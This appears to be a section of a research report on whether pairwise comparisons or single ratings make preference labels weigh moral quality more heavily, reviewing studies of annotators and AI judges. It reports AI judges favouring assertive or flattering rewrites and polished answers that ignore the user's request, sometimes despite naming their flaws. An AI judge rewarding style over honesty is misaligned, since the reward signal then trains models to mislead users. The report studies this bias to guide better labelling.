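### How a change in weights would affect the labels

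Suppose a user asks an AI model to advertise a used car with worn brakes. Answer A is plain and mentions the brakes. Answer B is livelier and leaves them out. Say that A is 1 unit better than B morally and 1 unit worse in appeal, and that an annotator's preference depends on a weighted sum of moral quality and appeal.

| | Weight on morality | Weight on appeal | A's lead (d) | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
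| Appeal counts more | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Morality counts more | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = +1 | 0.73 |

If single ratings reflected the weights in the first row and pairwise labels reflected those in the second, training on ratings would teach the model to write the lively advertisement, while training on pairwise labels would teach it to write the honest one, even if the answers and annotators were the same. These weights are invented, and the want/should proposition predicts only the direction of the change, not its size.

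A change this large could still be hard to notice across a whole dataset. Suppose morality and appeal conflict in only 40 of 1,000 pairs. Raising the moral answer's share of wins in those pairs from 27% to 73% would change about 18 labels. The overall rate of disagreement between the formats would hardly change, but those 18 labels might largely determine how a model trained on the data responds to people who want help deceiving someone.

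### Which formats developers use

Fageot and colleagues note that most applications, such as film websites, still use ratings by default, but that researchers have used comparisons to study ethical judgments and to train AI from human feedback. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' account of the standard procedure.

Developers also use AI judges, which are language models that label answers in place of people. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) identifies two predominant formats: direct assessment, in which the judge checks one answer against set criteria, and pairwise comparison. *GRP* (2025) describes pairwise judgment as dominant. Both are researchers' accounts of common practice, not counts of what companies do.

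Ashktorab and colleagues also asked 15 data scientists and engineers which format they preferred when working with an AI judge. Participants preferred direct assessment when they wanted clarity and control over individual items, and pairwise comparison when the criteria were nuanced or subjective. If developers in general share these preferences, they may be especially likely to use comparisons for ethical questions, where any effect of format on the weight given to moral considerations would matter most.

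A third format avoids part of the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes judges that give a separate verdict on each criterion in a list, called a rubric. In the paper's main tests, the judge considers one criterion at a time to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect improves judgments in others. If honesty is one of the criteria, the developer rather than the judge weighs it against liveliness, by deciding how to combine the verdicts.

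### How human labels differ between formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ratings and pairwise labels for the same answers in *Peering Through Preferences*. The small language model Alpaca-7B wrote the answers to everyday instructions. Thirteen online workers rated 1,000 of the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs and could call a pair equal. Four workers judged each item. All the workers were instructed to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their subjective judgment.

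Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and found that they differed from the pairwise labels for 59.4% of pairs. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14.2% the two formats produced opposite winners.

Even the 14.2% isn't purely an effect of format, because different people gave the ratings and the pairwise labels, and people often disagree even when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's pairwise labels with the combined labels of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a match as 1 and a tie on one side as a half. The same scoring puts agreement between the two formats at 40.6 + 45.0/2, or about 63%. The comparison is imperfect because the labels in both formats combined three workers' answers, which should make them more reliable than a single worker's. Still, the headline figure of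 59.4% greatly exaggerates how much the format matters.

Bansal and colleagues also compared joint and separate evaluation using the same response scale. Annotators saw two answers together and rated each from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of answers shown singly. The two sets of ratings disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This is close to a direct test of the want/should proposition, since only the number of answers in view changed. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities in the two modes.

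The paper doesn't report which kinds of answer gained from comparison, so the 58% disagreement rate is compatible with comparison helping the more ethical answers, hurting them, or making no systematic difference. It also doesn't report whether people or an AI model gave the paired ratings, or how often annotators would disagree with their own ratings if they repeated the task.

The annotators' explanations don't settle the direction of the effect either. In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated each answer alone penalized the dense one for not following the instructions. Comparison seems to have given appeal more weight here. But the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which annotators rate dense answers higher and prefer accuracy when they compare.

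The choice of format affects the trained system. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to ratings and another to pairwise labels, with GPT-3.5 Turbo producing both sets of labels. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to new instructions, and asked people to compare the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. Answers picked at random won 33.9% of these comparisons, those picked with the ratings model won 39.2%, and those picked with the pairwise model won 45.1%. When people rated the answers singly instead, the ratings model did slightly better, improving on random picks by about 5 points compared with about 4 for the pairwise model. A developer who evaluates a model in the same format as its training labels may therefore get an inflated result.

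Harmlessness was one of the three qualities in the guidelines, but Bansal and colleagues didn't analyze it separately and left the effect of format on harmfulness to future work.

Comparison may also make labels more consistent without changing what annotators value. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings singly and in pairs, and agreed with one another more when judging pairs. Agreement improved most for overall quality and least for the use of color, which fits the idea that comparison helps most when a criterion is vague. Moral quality is often vague too, so pairwise labels might express annotators' moral views more reliably than ratings do, even if annotators give those views the same weight in both.

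Pairwise labels from people contain some moral information. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), an analysis of human preference data, found that annotators were more likely to reject more toxic answers, although chosen and rejected answers overlapped a lot in toxicity. Chosen answers were also slightly longer. Whether an answer refused the request made little difference. Since the data contained no ratings of the same answers, we can't tell whether toxicity would have counted for more or less in a rating.

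### Style and substance in AI judges

Researchers have studied the effect of format more closely in AI judges, where the main concern is that comparison amplifies style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and recorded which answer each of four open AI models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, with instructions not to change any facts, even to correct errors.

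The rewriting changed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. All three kinds of rewriting had similar effects, and the large judges were no more resistant overall than the small ones.

This is partly because judges seldom declare a tie when they compare answers directly. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When scoring the answers separately, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge. When comparing them directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although ties were allowed. A judge who picks a winner between two answers that are equally good by the stated criterion must be using some other basis, and style is often the most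 obvious difference left.

A moral difference could decide the choice in the same way. If two car advertisements were equally lively and only one mentioned the brakes, a judge who never declares a tie might pick the honest one. But almost any two answers differ in style and many don't differ morally, so a tendency to magnify small differences will usually magnify differences of style.

Style can also outweigh a real fault in direct comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed all the formatting instructions with assertive answers that broke some of them. The assertive tone made judges' comparisons much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, but hardly affected the scores they gave each answer separately. This resembles the choice between the two car advertisements, except that the fault is in formatting rather than morals. A judge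 might treat dishonesty as more serious than a formatting error.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better format depends on the answers. They used ordinary answers from MT-Bench and a second set in which the worse answer looked polished but didn't do what the user had asked. The figures show how often each judge agreed with human labels:

| AI judge | Deceptive answers, scored singly | Deceptive answers, compared | Ordinary answers, scored singly | Ordinary answers, compared |
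|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

Comparing answers helped judges with ordinary answers but hurt them with deceptive ones, though for the strongest judge the harm was only about 2 points. Jeong and colleagues explain the pattern with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two engineers may favor the more fluent speaker, even though the other has better technical skills. If both speak equally well, comparing them helps the interviewer see which is the better engineer.

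Jeong and colleagues asked the judges to explain their reasoning before choosing, then examined 100 wrong verdicts on the deceptive answers. In 64 of them, the explanation accurately described the weaknesses of the answer the judge went on to prefer. Having GPT-4o mini analyze each answer separately before comparing them raised its accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1%. If judges treat moral faults the same way, a judge could identify an advertisement as dishonest and still choose it.

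The models used as judges in these two studies are now old, and newer ones may handle comparison better. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash against people's ratings of nearly 4,900 news items. On 11 of 12 measures, the models matched the human ratings better when they compared items than when they scored them directly, by up to about 4 percentage points. But nobody had tried to make the worse items look appealing, so they are more like Jeong and colleagues' ordinary answers than their deceptive ones.

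Telling an AI judge to consider only safety may not remove the influence of style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, measured how much more often they preferred the longer of two answers than people did. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 10 percentage points even when the criterion was safety. The test used only comparisons, so it doesn't show whether separate scores would have been less biased.

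Applying any of this to human annotators is risky. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. But developers also use AI judges to label training data, so the judges' tendencies matter even if people don't share them.

### Moral questions in different formats

None of these experiments measured how much weight annotators give to moral quality in each format, and no other known study has. The closest studies either asked language models moral questions in several formats or collected moral judgments in only one format.

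*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,079 dilemmas written with the help of an AI model. Each dilemma had six possible actions, which represented care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The models decided whether to take each action on its own, then chose among two, three or all six. They usually favored care and fairness, but their answers depended on the format. GPT-4o rarely chose sanctity when it had alternatives, but accepted it comparatively often when it was the only option. Llama-3-70B often chose authority from among many actions, but rejected it when it was the only option.

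These apparent joint-separate reversals don't require any change in moral weights. As with the two trolley switches, a model may approve several actions separately but can pick only one when they are presented together. A model may also reject every action separately but have to pick one from a list. The actions were also all meant to be morally defensible and equally compelling, so the choices in the study are between moral values rather than between morality and appeal.

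*MoralBench* (2024) asks language models to agree or disagree with single moral statements and also to compare statements. A researcher could use such a design to test whether moral considerations weigh differently in the two formats, but would need to add statements or answers that are both appealing and wrong.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) varied the evaluation mode but kept the same response scale, though its subject was money. Language models rated how gains and losses of up to £12 would feel, from −50 to +50. They rated the outcomes separately, in sequence with their earlier ratings in view, or all together. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of the feeling is proportional to the amount raised to a power. For the two models that did all three tasks, the power was about 0.2 when they rated outcomes separately, 0.3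 to 0.6 in sequence, and 0.9 to 1 together. At a power of 0.2, a gain of £10 feels only 1.6 times as good as a gain of £1, compared with about 9 times at a power of 0.95.

Amounts hardly affected judgments in separate evaluation but affected them almost in proportion to their size in joint evaluation, as the evaluability hypothesis would predict for people. If AI judges treat the number of people an answer might harm in the same way, comparing answers would give that number more influence. This doesn't imply that comparison would also give more influence to a moral fault that is simply present or absent.

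Other work shows that people's moral choices depend on which options they see. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-option dilemmas and added to each a compromise and an option that reframed the conflict. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time. The new options may simply have been better, so this isn't an inconsistency. But it does show that an annotator's choice between two answers may reveal little about what they think a good answer would be.

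Existing collections of moral labels can't easily fill the gap. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rate the moral acceptability of actions on a five-point scale. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 people judge which of two individuals is morally better, given their past actions. The questions and the material both differ, so comparing such datasets wouldn't isolate the effect of the label format. Scruples and Delphi, two 2021 projects that Choi and colleagues cite, include both judgments of single acts and comparisons between acts, but the material again differs along with the format.

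The ratings in *MM-SCALE* hint at how firmly people hold a moral judgment of a single case. Annotators had to confirm or change 5,284 ratings that differed from an AI model's by at least a point, and they changed only 6.9% of them. But people may stick to an answer just to appear consistent, and seeing that a model disagrees is different from seeing a second action.

### From the psychology to annotators

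The argument for expecting pairwise labels to favor ethics relies on an analogy that treats an answer's moral quality as the "should" attribute and its liveliness as the "want" attribute. But annotators differ in several ways from the people in the original experiments.

The most important difference is that an annotator judges answers for other people and gives up nothing by preferring the ethical one. A seller might be tempted to hide a car's worn brakes, but an annotator comparing advertisements for the car has little reason to favor the one that hides them, because she earns the same whichever she prefers. People who only imagine a situation tend to think about what they should do, so her rating of a single answer may already give ethics a lot of weight, which would leave comparison little to add. She may still be tempted by an answer that amuses her or lets her finish quickly, but these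 temptations are weak compared with money or a job.

Single ratings are also partly joint because raters remember earlier answers. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 13 people gave 4,000 ratings, or about 300 each. Marks and Vollberg found that when language models rated outcomes in sequence, their ratings fell between those from joint and separate evaluation, although the models had every earlier rating available and people have to rely on memory. If human raters also fall in between, pairwise labels and single ratings will differ less in practice than purely joint and purely separate evaluation do.

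Annotators' instructions may matter more than whether they compare responses or rate them. A participant choosing between cakes can use any standard she likes, but developers tell annotators what to look for. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of 83,000 preference entries with separate labels for harmlessness and helpfulness. An annotator who faithfully judges only harmlessness gives a response's appeal no weight in either format. Comparison could then change her labels only by helping her judge harmlessness more accurately or by letting appeal influence her despite the instructions.

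Such instructions still leave room for interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Labels this unstable could easily shift with the format, though we can't infer the direction of the shift from their instability.

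The evaluability hypothesis suggests that the direction of the difference will depend on the kind of moral fault. Fageot and colleagues observe that people can easily recognize climate denial as harmful, but find it harder to say which of two climate explainers a website should recommend more often. Many serious faults are equally obvious, like the towel supplier's conviction. If racism is easier to judge alone than humor, comparing two jokes would mainly help the funnier one, even if it is racist. But comparison may make a fault of omission easier to see. An annotator who sees only the lively advertisement may forget about the brakes, and notice the omission only when she reads the honest one.

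Finally, pairwise labels require a choice, and choosing can favor whichever attribute people consider most important. That attribute may be ethics if the guidelines put harmlessness first, but it may not be if they describe the task as finding the most helpful answer.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether pairwise labels give morality more weight, researchers would need to vary evaluation mode and response scale separately, using answers whose moral quality and appeal vary independently. Different annotators would do four tasks:

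| | Rating from 1 to 7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer in view** | Rate the answer | Accept or reject the answer |
| **Two answers in view** | Rate both answers | Pick one answer |

Each request would have four answers. For the car advertisement, these would be honest and lively, honest and dull, dishonest and lively, and dishonest and dull. Ideally, each annotator in the one-answer groups would judge only one answer. Another group could rate forty answers in a row, to show how much of any difference between the modes remains under normal working conditions.

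The researchers would have to check that the answers differ as intended. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) has a useful procedure for the moral part. Five annotators rated each pair of short texts, and the paper kept a moral pair only if at least four picked the intended better option and at least four saw the difference as mainly moral, not prudential, aesthetic or a matter of etiquette. The experiment would need a similar check on appeal. The researchers should also collect these labels with the answers shown both singly and in pairs, because importance ratings for coral reefs and myeloma reversed between separate and joint evaluation.

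Counting how often the honest, dull advertisement wins could mislead researchers if they look only at the pair in which morality and appeal conflict. For the one-answer groups, they could match one annotator's rating of that advertisement with another annotator's rating of the dishonest, lively one, and count the higher rating as a win. People use rating scales differently, though, and this noise pushes the result toward 50%. Suppose annotators in every group give appeal twice the weight of morality, and the noise in single ratings halves the apparent size of both weights. The honest advertisement would win 27% of direct comparisons and 38% of matched ratings. Annotators who gave ratings would therefore seem to weight morality more heavily, even though every group had the same values.

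Pairs that differ in only one respect solve this problem. Again assume weights of 1 and 2:

| | Two answers in view | One answer in view, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Honest beats dishonest, equally lively | 73% | 62% |
| Lively beats dull, equally honest | 88% | 73% |
| Implied weights (morality, appeal) | 1 and 2 | 0.5 and 1 |

Running the Bradley-Terry formula backward turns each percentage into a weight. The weights differ between the columns, but appeal counts for twice as much as morality in both, so the researchers would correctly conclude that the format had not changed the balance. The competing explanations predict different changes in that balance:

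| Explanation | Predicted change in the weight of morality relative to appeal |
|---|---|
| Want/should proposition | Rises when annotators see two answers, whether they rate or choose |
| Prominence principle | Rises with choosing among annotators who put morality first, and falls among those who put appeal first |
| Evaluability | Rises with two answers in view if the moral difference is harder to judge alone than appeal, and falls if it is easier |
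| Amplified style | Falls when annotators see two answers |

Suppose the moral answer wins 50% of the time in one group and 55% in another. A study would need about 1,560 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual two-sided 5% test. With the 500 pairs that people compared for Bansal and colleagues, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more. Testing whether seeing two answers has an effect 5 points larger on choices than on ratings would take about 3,100 judgments per group.

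More judgments are needed if they are not independent. Forty judgments from one annotator provide less information than one judgment from each of forty people, because a strict annotator will be strict throughout. If judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95, to about 4,600 per group. Matching ratings from different people also takes two ratings for every comparison.

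Two additions would address the doubts about annotators. The researchers could tell half of them to judge answers on overall quality and the other half to consider only ethics. If the format affects only the first group's judgments, developers could avoid its effect by asking about ethics separately. The researchers could also give some participants a stake in the result, for example by letting them sell an item in a market game with the advertisement they prefer and keep part of the price. Unlike ordinary annotators, those participants would be tempted, as a seller is, not to mention the brakes.
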